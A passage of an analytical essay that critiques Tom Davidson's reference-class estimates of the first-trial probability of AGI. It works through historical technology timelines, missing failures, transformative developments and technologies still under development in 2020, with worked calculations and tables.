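| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895: electron unknown | 1970: standard model complete | 75 |
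| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Chemistry | 1789: Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Solar power | 1881: first panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of US power | 148 |

Davidson's main report refers to 11 examples with a median of 75 years, and the supplement gives a mean of 78 years, but the list has only 10 entries. Both figures are correct if DNA counts as two examples, one ending in 1957 and the other in 2020, by which time scientists could cut and paste DNA in living cells.

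The choice of dates matters more than the extra example. Davidson ends the nuclear entry with the bomb, which gives 15 years, but he also mentions the first nuclear power plant in 1951, which would give 21. If the effort could only begin once physicists had discovered fission, in late 1938, the bomb took about 7 years.

The dates for computing are even more flexible. Davidson's list starts with a working electronic computer in 1945 and ends with billions of people online, so its 70 years measure how long an existing invention took to spread. Davidson's reviewers suggested alternatives, including the time from a technology's inception to its realisation, which for computers would run from Babbage to Turing. Charles Babbage described a mechanical general-purpose computer in 1837, 108 years before the electronic one on the list. Counting from 1936, when Alan Turing published his theory of a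 universal computing machine, to 1945 gives only 9 years.

Solar power, steam power and electrification also start from technology that already worked. Removing computing and these three leaves seven durations (DNA is still counted twice), with a median of 69 years and a mean of 61. The averages are therefore fairly stable, even though some individual durations could easily be several times longer or shorter.

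A bigger problem is that Davidson chose the end points knowing what had happened. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, and nobody in 1900 was working towards a jet with 366 seats. AI researchers, by contrast, named their goal before they knew how to reach it. A historian could write a similar entry for AI, running from the Dartmouth conference in 1956 to 2023, when more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT. Its length of 67 years would be in line with the rest of the list, but it would not be evidence of how long AGI takes.

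### How the list becomes three numbers

With one virtual success, Davidson's three values imply the following chances. The last column takes account of the failure to build AGI by 2020.

| First-trial probability | Within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3000 (lower bound) | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 1/300 (conservative) | 9% | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
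| 1/50 (optimistic) | 38% | 51% | 67% | 12% |

Davidson sets a lower bound of about 1/3000 on the first-trial probability by asking how pessimistic a reasonable person could be. Given what research has achieved in a few decades, he thinks it would be overconfident to give AI research less than a 3 percent chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century of sustained effort, or less than a 1 percent chance in thirty years. The first condition gives a value of about 1/3230 and the second about 1/2970. He thinks the true value is probably above 1/1000. In the shorter post, he favours at least a 5 percent chance within fifty years, which also implies a value of at least about 1/1000.

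The 3 percent is a judgment and doesn't come from the list, but the list does support it. Eight of the ten entries took less than a century. Even if 250 other fields with comparable goals had each worked for a century and failed, the success rate would be eight out of 260, or just over 3 percent. Someone who rejects the bound therefore has to believe either that failures were extremely common or that the successes on the list have little to do with AGI.

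The two estimates depend much more on the list. Davidson notes that if AGI took about as long as the average entry, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. He suggests 1/50 for anyone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker achievements. Such a person would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2005. Each year without AGI should have lowered their estimate of the chance that it would arrive in the next year, from 1/50 at the start to 1/114 by 2020.

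Davidson's conservative estimate allows for selection bias in the list and for several reasons to think that AGI is harder than the entries on it. He divides his figure by three for selection bias alone, which already takes it from 1/100 to 1/300. The other reasons can therefore have had little effect on the final number, beyond leading him to start from the bottom of the range. He also checked the answer against his intuition, and a 25 percent chance of success in the first century felt roughly right to him as a conservative view.

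### The missing failures

Davidson deliberately picked only successes for the list. He acknowledges this and points out that, from the standpoint of 1956, AI might have been more like the failures he left out.

An example with assumed numbers shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose 11 projects succeeded after an average of 75 years each. That makes 11 successes in 825 years of work, or

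11/825 = 1/75 per year.

Now suppose that for every project that succeeded, two others worked for 75 years without reaching their goal. These 22 projects add 1,650 years of work and no successes, so the rate becomes

11/(825 + 1,650) = 11/2,475 = 1/225 per year.

Davidson's threefold reduction of the rate for unrecorded failures would be right if about two comparable projects had failed for each one that succeeded. If ten had failed for each success, the rate would be 1/825. Davidson did not base his reduction on a count of failures, and it is hard to see where he could have found one.

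The rate also depends on how long the failed projects lasted. If all 22 had ended after 25 years, they would have added only 550 years of work, and the rate would be 1/125. Davidson's model counts only years of sustained effort, and he doubts that a field with no prospects would keep going for long. If AI research has continued for many years, that is some evidence that it resembles the successes.

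The argument has some force, but fusion power shows its limits. Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s, and it has yet to produce a commercial power plant. A field can apparently keep its funding for decades by making progress, even if no one can say how much work remains.

Some failed efforts lasted much longer. Davidson's reviewers also suggested a class of very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. If alchemy counts as a single 1,500-year project, adding it to the 11 successes lowers the rate from 1/75 to about 1/211, nearly as much as adding the 22 shorter failures does. Alchemy fails Davidson's feasibility condition by modern standards, but the alchemists thought their goal was feasible, and people judging the feasibility of AGI in 1956 could likewise consult only the experts of their own time.

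### A dataset of ten fields

In one attempt at better records, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a particular technology, with support from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know how such fields become self-sustaining, meaning able to attract the money and people they need without relying on a particular small group of researchers or funders.

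For most fields, the dataset records which of a fixed set of factors were present in each year from 1920 to 2020. The guide to the dataset, *Overview*, gives the number of factors as 30, although Snodin's analysis uses 29. The factors include whether the field had at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted that the work might fail, whether an early prototype existed, and whether the field had a prestigious advocate.

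The record for AI stops at its first "winter", when funders lost confidence in the field. AI had 2 of the factors in 1920 and 17 in 1956. It had 20 in 1963, when DARPA, the American military research agency, began funding a large programme, and 15 in 1974, when DARPA cut its support.

Snodin and Kinniment also decided when each field became self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, give these years and reasons:

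| Field | Self-sustaining from | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth conference brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest, after a theoretical result with implications for security |
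| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two papers with the first working examples |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The US began a national nanotechnology programme |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found how to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | A prototype burger had a public unveiling |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Never | |
| Engineered negligible senescence (preventing ageing) | Never | |

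The eight fields that became self-sustaining took between 5 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. The other two had not become self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Unlike Davidson's list, the dataset includes these unfinished cases. The eight successes took 188 years in total, or one success per 23.5 years of work, but adding the 71 years from the two unfinished fields lowers the rate to one per 32 years. Snodin used the Kaplan-Meier method and got a similar average of 31 years.

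These records are much better than Davidson's list, but they cover a different outcome. A field becomes self-sustaining when its future is reasonably secure, which can happen long before it comes close to its goal. The clearest case is AI, which the dataset counts as a success in 1956, the year Davidson starts counting failures. Fusion became self-sustaining in 1955, and its researchers are still working towards a power plant.

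The rate of 1/32 is therefore no use as a first-trial probability for AGI. Putting it into Davidson's model would give a 14 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which is more than his optimistic value gives. The rate could help to estimate how quickly a new field will become established, but AI was already established by the start of the period Davidson asks about.

Someone could instead date the same ten fields by when they reached their goals. AI and fusion would become unfinished cases of more than sixty years each, while RNA vaccines would count as a success in 2020, when regulators authorised the first ones. Other fields would be harder to classify. A restaurant in Singapore began selling chicken grown from cells in 2020, but cultured meat has hardly begun to replace farmed meat, and people could disagree about which of these was the goal. Snodin and Kinniment had looked for technologies with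 a clear end point, so this problem would probably be worse for fields chosen without that condition.

Even the dates they did record often depended on judgment. Kinniment was unsure of her date for fusion, 1955, which she chose partly because it lay about halfway between false reports of a breakthrough in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. The same person decided when a field became self-sustaining and which factors were present, so they may have favoured years in which several factors appeared together. Snodin thought there was weak evidence of this. When he moved the dates at random, typically by about three years, the general relationship between the factors and success remained.

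More careful records didn't solve the problem of missing failures either. Snodin says it was hard to identify fields that had made some progress but never become self-sustaining, let alone find data on them. He thinks he and Kinniment probably chose their two examples of such fields because they knew people interested in effective altruism and futurism, who tend to talk about very ambitious technologies. Both fields lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists. This may be a real difference between fields that fail and fields that succeed, or it may only reflect which failures these communities remember. Two failures for every success would justify Davidson's reduction, but the dataset has two failures and eight successes.

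### Whether AGI is harder than the examples

Even with better data on success rates, we wouldn't know whether AGI resembles a typical ambitious technology. The durations on Davidson's list range from 15 to 148 years. He judges this class to be the most relevant of the four, but that doesn't show which end of the range AGI is closer to.

Davidson himself gives several reasons to expect AGI to be harder than the entries on the list. It may be more ambitious. It may also take the form of thousands of specialised systems, as the researcher Eric Drexler has suggested, in which case extending them to every human task could easily take more than a century and require several separate breakthroughs. Davidson's definition allows AGI to be such a collection, but the collection would still have to cover virtually everything people can do. Few of the achievements on the list had to be nearly as complete.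 Solar power, for instance, made the list while supplying 2.6 percent of the world's electricity.

He also suggests that fields may be less likely to reach a goal they set in advance than to find something valuable by exploring, so AI research could transform the world without producing AGI. This is a bigger problem for the list than he implies. The class is meant to consist of technologies that a field is explicitly trying to build, but several entries, such as the standard model and the periodic table, are scientific discoveries that nobody had specified beforehand. If exploration does succeed more often, a list made up largely of its results will make explicit goals look easier to reach than they are.

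At least one difference favours AGI, which is that AI adds researchers faster than a typical research field. Davidson treats AI as a typical field when he uses this class, but typical fields grow by about 4 percent a year, and his preferred source put AI's growth at 11 percent. At those rates, a typical field doubles in size in about 18 years and AI in less than 7. Davidson allows for the faster growth separately, through his other definitions of a trial.

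None of these differences has been measured, so a forecaster can only ask how large they would have to be to matter. Suppose someone accepts the rate of 1/225 from the example with 22 failures, but thinks AGI would take ten times as long as the average project in the class. The rate then falls to 1/2250, which is still above Davidson's lower bound. On these assumptions, his conservative estimate of 1/300 is more than seven times too high.

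## Technologies that transformed work and society

The record of ambitious technologies is mostly evidence against a very low first-trial probability. Davidson also found evidence against a high one in the history of developments that transformed work and society, which have been rare. If AGI would be such a development, it should be no more likely in a given year than these developments have been in general. On this basis, he put the first-trial probability below 1/130.

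Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, describes a common reaction to claims that have no obvious flaw but seem "just too wild" to be likely, such as that someone's startup will be the next Google. The reaction is reasonable even from someone who knows nothing about the company, because hardly any startups get that far. People often dismiss AGI in a similar way because it would change so much.

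Davidson chose 2036 for his forecasts so he could compare them with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10 percent. A first-trial probability of 1/130 gives a 7.7 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

### Why rare events limit the chance of AGI

If AGI would transform society, the chance that it arrives in any given year cannot exceed the chance that a transformative development occurs that year. AGI would be one such development, and other technologies might transform society too.

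Doubts about AGI's impact loosen this limit only a little. If a forecaster thinks AGI has an 80 percent chance of being transformative, the chance of AGI multiplied by 0.8 has to stay below 1/130, so the limit on the chance of AGI rises to 1/104. Davidson's definition makes a large impact fairly likely, because it requires AGI to do cognitive work at no greater cost than a person. The impact might still take decades, as it did with steam power, but such a delay changes the dates of transformative developments much more than their frequency.

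The inference from past frequency to present chance is the weaker step. Someone who thinks AGI is close can accept the inequality and conclude that a transformative development is close as well. In 1944, a physicist on the Manhattan Project would have been foolish to estimate the chance of an atomic bomb in 1945 from how often people had invented new kinds of explosive. History can limit a forecast only if the forecaster has no better evidence about the technology itself. Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who went into isolation in 1956, has no such evidence, but most people forecasting AGI today do.

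### Whether impact says anything about difficulty

Davidson rates this class "somewhat informative", partly because he believes that a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is to develop. This is plausible because people want powerful technologies and so tend to build the easy ones early, leaving mostly hard ones. AGI's impact would also come from its ability to do nearly every kind of cognitive work, and this breadth is a large part of what makes it hard to develop.

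A technology's impact is only loosely related to how hard it is to develop. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after mould contaminated one of his dishes, and it changed medicine. Physicists spent decades building instruments that could detect gravitational waves, and their success changed hardly anyone's work. The prospect of a large impact also attracts money and researchers, which can speed up development.

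Past transformations may also have been rare because few possible technologies would change so much, and those few may take no longer to build than others. In that case, a forecaster who already knows that AGI is one of them learns little about its timing from their rarity.

### Reconstructing the bound of 1/130

Davidson assumes that two transformative developments have occurred, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. His main report gives these assumptions and the resulting probability, but leaves the calculation to a supplement, *How often do tech events as impactful as AGI occur?* Readers cannot check the calculation from the main report alone, because it does not show how much progress he spread the two events over. If he simply divided the number of events by the amount of progress, that progress must have been equivalent to 260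 years at the modern pace, since his answer is 1/130, or 2/260.

Figures elsewhere in his report come close to this total. He calculated them to answer a different objection, that people have tried to automate their work since society began, so a forecaster should count failures from 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent, whether the first-trial probability was 1/50 or 1/1000.

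Davidson thought ancient years should count for less, so he gave each year a weight. He tried weighting by world population, by the percentage growth of world output, and by the percentage growth of output per person in France. He scaled each set of weights to average one over the years from 1956 to 2020. Under the population weighting, for example, a year with a tenth of that period's average population counts as a tenth of a year. The figures in the table are his totals plus the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, divided by two, the number of events.

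| Weight given to each year | Equivalent years, 5000 BC to 1956 | Equivalent years to 2020 | Rate implied by two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 6,955 | 7,019 | 1/3,510 |
| World population | 168 | 232 | 1/116 |
| Growth of world output | 220 | 284 | 1/142 |
| Growth of French output per person | 139 | 203 | 1/102 |

The bound of 1/130 lies between the figures for population and world output. The French measure, which is supposed to track technological progress most directly, gives a higher rate. An earlier starting date might explain part of the difference. The two events are presumably the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Farming began several thousand years before 5000 BC, so a period containing both has to start earlier. But those extra millennia would have to add 57 equivalent years to reach 260 on the French measure, which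 seems like a lot when technology advanced so slowly.

A forecaster could also apply the bound differently and get more than 7.7 percent. Davidson uses it to limit the starting belief in 1956, then lowers that belief because 64 years passed without AGI. But the argument only limits the chance in each year, and a chance of 1/130 in each of the 16 years after 2020 adds up to about 12 percent.

### Choosing how to weight the past

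Davidson lists three measures and notes that each is more relevant than the one before but harder to estimate. The trade-off between relevance and data quality therefore also applies within a single reference class. Population is the easiest to estimate, but using it assumes that twice as many people make twice as much technological progress. This ignores everything that makes a modern researcher more productive than an ancient farmer. Growth in world output is a better sign of progress, but nobody recorded the output of the ancient world.

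In notes to the version of his report on Open Philanthropy's old website, Davidson says he chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In many standard economic models, output per person grows at the same rate as technology in the long run, but Davidson expected output per person to miss some ancient progress because better techniques often led to a larger population rather than a higher standard of living. If so, 139 equivalent years is too few, and the true rate of transformative developments is lower than 1/102.

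A little arithmetic shows how much the poor data matter. When the weights are growth rates, the total depends almost entirely on how much larger output was at the end of the period than at the start:

equivalent years ≈ ln(final output / initial output) / average growth rate since 1956

The logarithm makes errors much less damaging. If world output has grown at about 4 percent a year since 1956, doubling the estimate for 5000 BC removes only about 17 of the 220 equivalent years. French output per person has grown more slowly, at about 2 percent a year, so the same error would remove about 35 of its 139 equivalent years.

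The three totals differ by a factor of only 1.6, but they are not independent. Estimates of ancient output rely heavily on estimates of ancient population, so an error in the population figures can affect more than one total. All three also assume that twice as much progress means twice the chance of a transformative development. If such developments depend on rare discoveries that general progress does little to bring closer, all the weights are wrong.

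Davidson also used these totals to forecast AGI directly, treating the equivalent years before 1956 as extra years of failure. A first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC then gives a 4.0 to 5.0 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9 percent if the counting starts in 1956. Starting from 1/300 gives 2.7 to 3.1 percent instead of 4.2. With one virtual success, 139 failures lower 1/100 to 1/239, and the forecaster can continue from 1956 as before. Even Laplace's starting value of one half gives only 5.3 to 7.3 percent, because so many early failures remove nearly all the effect of starting high.

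### How many events count

The choice of two events matters more than the choice of weights. Davidson says very few developments, possibly none, have had an impact comparable to AGI's. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that rates technologies by magnitude, as earthquakes are rated. It gives the top score of 10 to a future with AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots almost as capable at physical work, and major advances in materials and manufacturing. Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb all score lower, and only the rise of Homo sapiens as the dominant species scores as high. By that standard, nothing since 5000 BC would qualify for Davidson's class. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because his definition of AGI requires neither robots nor new materials.

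*The next technological revolution could come this century* (2023) uses three events: the rise of Homo sapiens, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Adding electricity and computers would enlarge the class. Any standard for inclusion that AGI would meet gives a valid upper limit on the probability of AGI, since AGI would belong to the class. A stricter standard lowers this limit but leaves fewer events from which to estimate it.

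The table below keeps the total at 260 equivalent years and varies the number of events.

| Events | Events divided by years | 95% interval for the yearly rate | Rate if every value was equally likely at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/70 | 1/260 |
| 1 | 1/260 | 1/10,300 to 1/47 | 1/130 |
| 2 | 1/130 | 1/1,070 to 1/36 | 1/87 |
| 3 | 1/87 | 1/420 to 1/30 | 1/65 |

The intervals assume that events occur independently at a constant rate per equivalent year, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of events over the whole period, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The lower limit for two events is the value of λ at which two or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

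1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24.

The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.2.

The upper limit of the interval is about thirty times the lower one. Dividing both by 260 gives the yearly rates in the table. A cautious forecaster who used the upper limit to cap the yearly rate for AGI would get 1/36. Davidson already thought that anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify, so a cap of 1/36 would exclude nothing new.

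But a forecaster doesn't have to use the top of the interval. The first-trial probability is a degree of belief, so the relevant limit is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. That average depends on what they believed before looking at the record. If they considered every rate equally likely, the average after k events in T years is (k + 1)/T, which gives 1/87 for two events. Dividing events by years gives the right average only if they initially strongly favoured very low rates. The 1/87 figure is probably too high, because treating all rates as equally likely is overoptimistic in much the same way as Laplace's rule. Still, it shows that 1/130 is not a particularly cautious upper bound.

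The last column also shows that a count of zero doesn't make AGI impossible. It would lower the limit to about 1/260, which is still slightly above Davidson's central value for AGI.

The starting date also affects the count. If the period starts with the Neolithic Revolution because it is the first event on the list, that event was certain to be included, and only the Industrial Revolution occurred after the counting began. One event in 260 equivalent years gives a rate of 1/260, half of Davidson's bound.

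### Long-run economic growth

The history of economic growth is a fuller version of the same evidence because it also includes the periods between revolutions. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided this history into three periods of roughly steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new period could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days instead of years.

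Hanson's pattern contains only two transitions, so it has the same small-sample problem as Davidson's count. The dates of the revolutions support a similar extrapolation. Homo sapiens appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution began about 250 years ago. The second gap was about 25 times shorter than the first. If the next gap were shorter by the same factor, it would last about 480 years and end in the 2200s, but this forecast relies on a single ratio. *The next technological revolution could come this century* concludes only that the record is consistent with another revolution this century that takes just a few years. With so few events, the record is also consistent with a much longer wait.

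David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) replaces separate periods with one continuous process. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC, and its central projection had output becoming infinite around 2047. He did not expect this literally to happen. A simplified version without the shocks explains how such a date arises. Suppose the growth rate g rises with output Y:

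g = aY^b.

If b is zero, growth is steady and output never becomes infinite. If b is positive, each increase in output speeds up the next, and output becomes infinite after 1/(bg) years, where g is today's growth rate. At 3 percent growth, this takes about 33 years if b is 1 and about 67 years if b is 0.5.

Much of the evidence for b comes from comparing modern growth with ancient growth, for which the data are worst. Economists typically estimate ancient output by multiplying an uncertain population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Estimates of the world's population two thousand years ago differ by a factor of about two. In a hypothetical example, output grew at 0.1 percent a year when it was a hundredth of its present size and grows at 3 percent now, so b is about 0.74 and the wait is 45 years. If the ancient rate were instead 0.3 percent, b would be 0.5 and the wait would be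 67 years.

Growth in modern times is much better recorded, and it hasn't followed this pattern. Davidson mentions the strikingly consistent growth in US output per person over the past 150 years as a possible reason to doubt that growth will speed up. But he also cites models by Lee, Kremer and Roodman that extrapolate from the long-run record and predict much faster growth this century. The US data are more reliable and more recent but contain no transition like the ones the argument is about, while the long-run data contain two that are very badly recorded.

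The usual explanation for the earlier acceleration is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This cycle weakened in rich countries because people had fewer children as their incomes rose. AGI could restart it, since a growing economy could pay for more machines to do research. But Roodman's date is not independent evidence about when AGI will arrive, because extrapolating the old acceleration assumes that something will replace population growth in the cycle, and AGI is one of the main candidates. A forecaster who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2047 therefore has reason to doubt the extrapolation too.

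## Technologies under development in 2020

Davidson also derived an upper limit on the first-trial probability from technologies still under development in 2020. His main reason for not giving AGI a tiny probability was that a serious research field was trying to build it, but other fields were trying to build ambitious technologies too. If the same reasoning, applied to all of them, implies far more breakthroughs in the next decade than anyone expects, it probably gives AGI too high a probability.

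Davidson made this argument in a supplement called *Don't expect too many very high impact technologies to be developed*. He concluded that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, or below 1/300 in a version he called aggressive. His central value for AGI is also 1/300, so anyone who accepted the aggressive version would have to treat that value as the upper limit.

### From ten technologies to an upper limit

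The supplement lists technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 and had at least a 10 percent chance of being transformative. For the calculation, Davidson assumed there were ten such technologies. He expected an average of fewer than 0.5 successes among them over ten years, or fewer than 0.25 in the aggressive version.

Ten technologies with ten years each make 100 years of work. An average of 0.5 successes in that time gives each technology a 1/200 chance of success per year, and 0.25 successes gives 1/400. These are limits on the yearly chance in 2020, and the first-trial probability can be higher because the failures since each field began have already lowered the estimate. With one virtual success and 100 failed years behind each technology, a chance of 1/200 in 2020 corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 1/400 corresponds to 1/300. The 100 failed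 years aren't in the main report, but assuming them reproduces both of its limits. With half a virtual success, 50 failed years lower the estimate just as much, so the fields needn't be a century old. Fifty years seems more accurate for many technologies, since physicists first proposed quantum computers only around 1980.

By the same formula that gave the chance of AGI by 2036, a technology with a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failed years behind it has a 10/(N + n + 9) chance of succeeding within ten years. Multiplying by ten gives the average number of successes among ten technologies:

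| First-trial probability | No failed years so far | 50 failed years each | 100 failed years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 1/50 | 1.7 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 1/100 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1/300 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1/1000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The check works well against very high first-trial probabilities in young fields, where Laplace's rule predicts about nine successes out of ten. In fields with a century of failure, even Laplace's rule predicts fewer than one success, because the past failures have greatly lowered its estimates. In those fields, first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/100 predict 0.63 and 0.48 successes, and hardly anyone's expectations are precise enough to choose between them.

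### Where the 0.5 comes from

The other three classes are based on events that have already happened, however badly recorded. In 2020 nobody knew which of these technologies would succeed by 2030, so the expected number of successes was Davidson's own judgment. The limit is very sensitive to that number. If each technology has 100 failed years behind it, expecting one success per decade gives no limit at all, because even Laplace's rule predicts only 0.90 successes. Expecting 0.1 successes gives a limit of about 1/900.

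One way to check the judgment is to compare it with the history of transformative developments. Davidson drew a rate of 1/130 a year from that history, or about 0.08 per decade, which is far below 0.5. If all ten technologies were certain to be transformative, their combined total would stay within 0.08 only if the first-trial probability were below about 1/1200, which would rule out his whole preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

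But a technology needed only a 10 percent chance of being transformative to get onto the list. If all ten had exactly that chance, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would imply 0.48 finished technologies in a decade but only 0.05 transformative ones, which is well within the historical rate. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely the average technology on the list is to transform society, and the 10 percent minimum gives only a lower bound for that.

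The length of the list also matters, and the rule for inclusion was somewhat arbitrary. If the list had five technologies instead of ten and the expected number of successes stayed at 0.5, there would be no limit. With twenty technologies, the limit would tighten to about 1/290, nearly the same as in the aggressive version. A forecaster who adds technologies to the list should expect more successes, but people who judge the total by intuition may not raise it enough.

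### Evidence that the model leaves out

A forecaster who expects few successes by 2030 is probably drawing on what they know about the technologies. Someone asked about fusion in 2020 could see that nobody was building a commercial fusion plant, and that a plant would take years to build. Davidson similarly argues that we can rule out colonising Mars in the near future because the early signs would be obvious. His model leaves such evidence out, which may explain why it predicts more successes than the forecaster expects, if it does, even if its first-trial probability is not too high.

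This could account for the whole discrepancy. Suppose each of the ten technologies has already failed to arrive for 100 years, and the forecaster can tell that none will arrive in the first five years of the decade. Laplace's rule then gives only 0.45 expected successes over the decade, so even a first-trial probability of one half would stay within the limit of 0.5.

The same kind of evidence has a large effect on the AGI forecast. Davidson found that ruling out AGI before 2025 reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. He made that adjustment without changing the first-trial probability. A fair check would treat the other technologies the same way, starting with what someone would expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to develop each one. Someone who has read about fusion or quantum computing for years will find it hard to form such an expectation.

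### How far AGI can differ from the others

Davidson also considers the objection that his framework would give too much probability to crazy events, such as the arrival of the Messiah. He replies that such events call for different inputs. Their first-trial probability should be lower, as with the philosopher's stone. People have also been looking for some of these events for centuries, which adds failed trials, and there is more reason to think they are impossible.

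These distinctions are sensible, but they also make the consistency check easier to evade. If the reasoning predicts too many breakthroughs elsewhere, a defender can lower the inputs for those technologies without changing those for AGI. There is some justification for this, even with respectable technologies. AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, whereas most of the technologies on the list are not central to their fields, which probably put less effort into them as a result.

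Allowing for the chance that some technologies are impossible has a similar effect. Suppose each of the ten technologies started with a 20 percent chance of being impossible, the figure Davidson uses for AGI in his most pessimistic estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, 100 years of failure would raise that chance to 43 percent. The expected number of successes in the next decade would fall from 0.63 to 0.36, so 1/50 would pass the check.

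Davidson has another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities, which doesn't depend on a list of technologies. He again starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible, then calculates how much the failures up to 2020 should raise that chance. It rises to 29 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 37 percent with 1/50 and 52 percent with 1/20. He thinks the larger increases are implausible, since six decades without AGI are weak evidence that nobody can ever build it. He considers this a strong reason to stay below 1/20 but only a weak one to stay below 1/100.

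The check also covers only the part of his forecast that counts trials in calendar years. His higher figures came from the fast growth in the number of AI researchers and the computing power used in AI. Ten technologies whose fields grow more slowly can't show whether those figures are too high.

Davidson called the class highly relevant in principle, because "we shouldn't trust this methodology if applying it elsewhere leads to unrealistic predictions". In practice, he found this objection hard to make cleanly, had very little confidence in the numbers and rated the class only weakly informative. He concluded that values above 1/100 might lead to implausible results, but could not give a good argument that lower values would. By his account, the case for the 1/300 limit is much weaker than the case for 1/100.

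### What has happened since 2020

Unlike a list of past achievements, this class becomes more informative over time, as more of its outcomes become known. Three of the fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied were still far from their goals in 2020, and a forecaster could reasonably have put them on a list like Davidson's.

The first technology is fusion power, which no plant was supplying to a grid at the end of 2025. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment fell far short of what a power plant would need. In 2024 the international ITER project, which had planned to start operating its reactor in 2025, proposed to begin research in 2034 instead.

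Google reported in December 2024 that errors on its Willow quantum chip became rarer as Google used more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to protect each piece of information. Large quantum computers depend on this kind of error reduction. But Willow had only 105 qubits, and a machine that could break widely used encryption would need many thousands. Cultured meat reached American customers in 2023, when regulators allowed two companies to sell chicken grown from cells. Florida and Alabama banned its sale the next year.

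All three technologies made progress, but none had transformed anything by the end of 2025. Davidson's model would count those years as failures for each technology, just as it would if there had been no progress.

RNA vaccines are harder to classify. A list from January 2020 could have included them, but they were no longer a future technology when Davidson published his report in March 2021. They saved a great many lives, though people could disagree about whether they transformed society. With only ten technologies and so few expected successes, one borderline case can determine whether the forecast looks too high or too low.

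The table shows how much we can learn from six years. It assumes ten technologies, each with 100 failed years, whose successes are independent.

| First-trial probability | Expected successes in six years | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.39 | 67% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 0.29 | 74% | 22% |
| 1/300 | 0.15 | 86% | 13% |
| 1/1000 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Six years without a success is the most likely result in every row, so it is weak evidence about which row is right. Someone who began by thinking 1/100 and 1/1000 equally likely would still give 1/100 a 44 percent chance. A single success would instead raise that chance to 81 percent, so it matters a lot whether RNA vaccines count as one.

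Waiting for more failures is a slow way to test the upper limit. If the first-trial probability were 1/100, the ten technologies would have to go about 70 years without a success before the chance of such a record fell to 5 percent. The wait could be longer if the technologies are not independent. A funding cut or a recession could delay several at once, which would make ten failures weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Better AI could also speed up research in many fields together, so several breakthroughs in the late 2020s might be stronger evidence about AI than about how hard the technologies originally were.

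An older list would provide outcomes much sooner. Davidson suggested collecting the things that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them. The list would have to come from documents written at the time and include the ideas that later sounded foolish, or it would have the same selection bias as his list of successful technologies.

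## Technology cost curves

Researchers know much more about how quickly existing technologies become cheaper than about how long new ones take to invent. They have yearly prices for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and can test a forecasting rule on thousands of past cases. None of Davidson's four reference classes is nearly as well measured. But price records begin only once somebody is making the product, so forecasters can't use them to estimate a first-trial probability for AGI. The records can help forecast when AGI will arrive only if the forecaster also assumes what AGI requires, such as a certain amount of computation.

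### Moore's law and Wright's law

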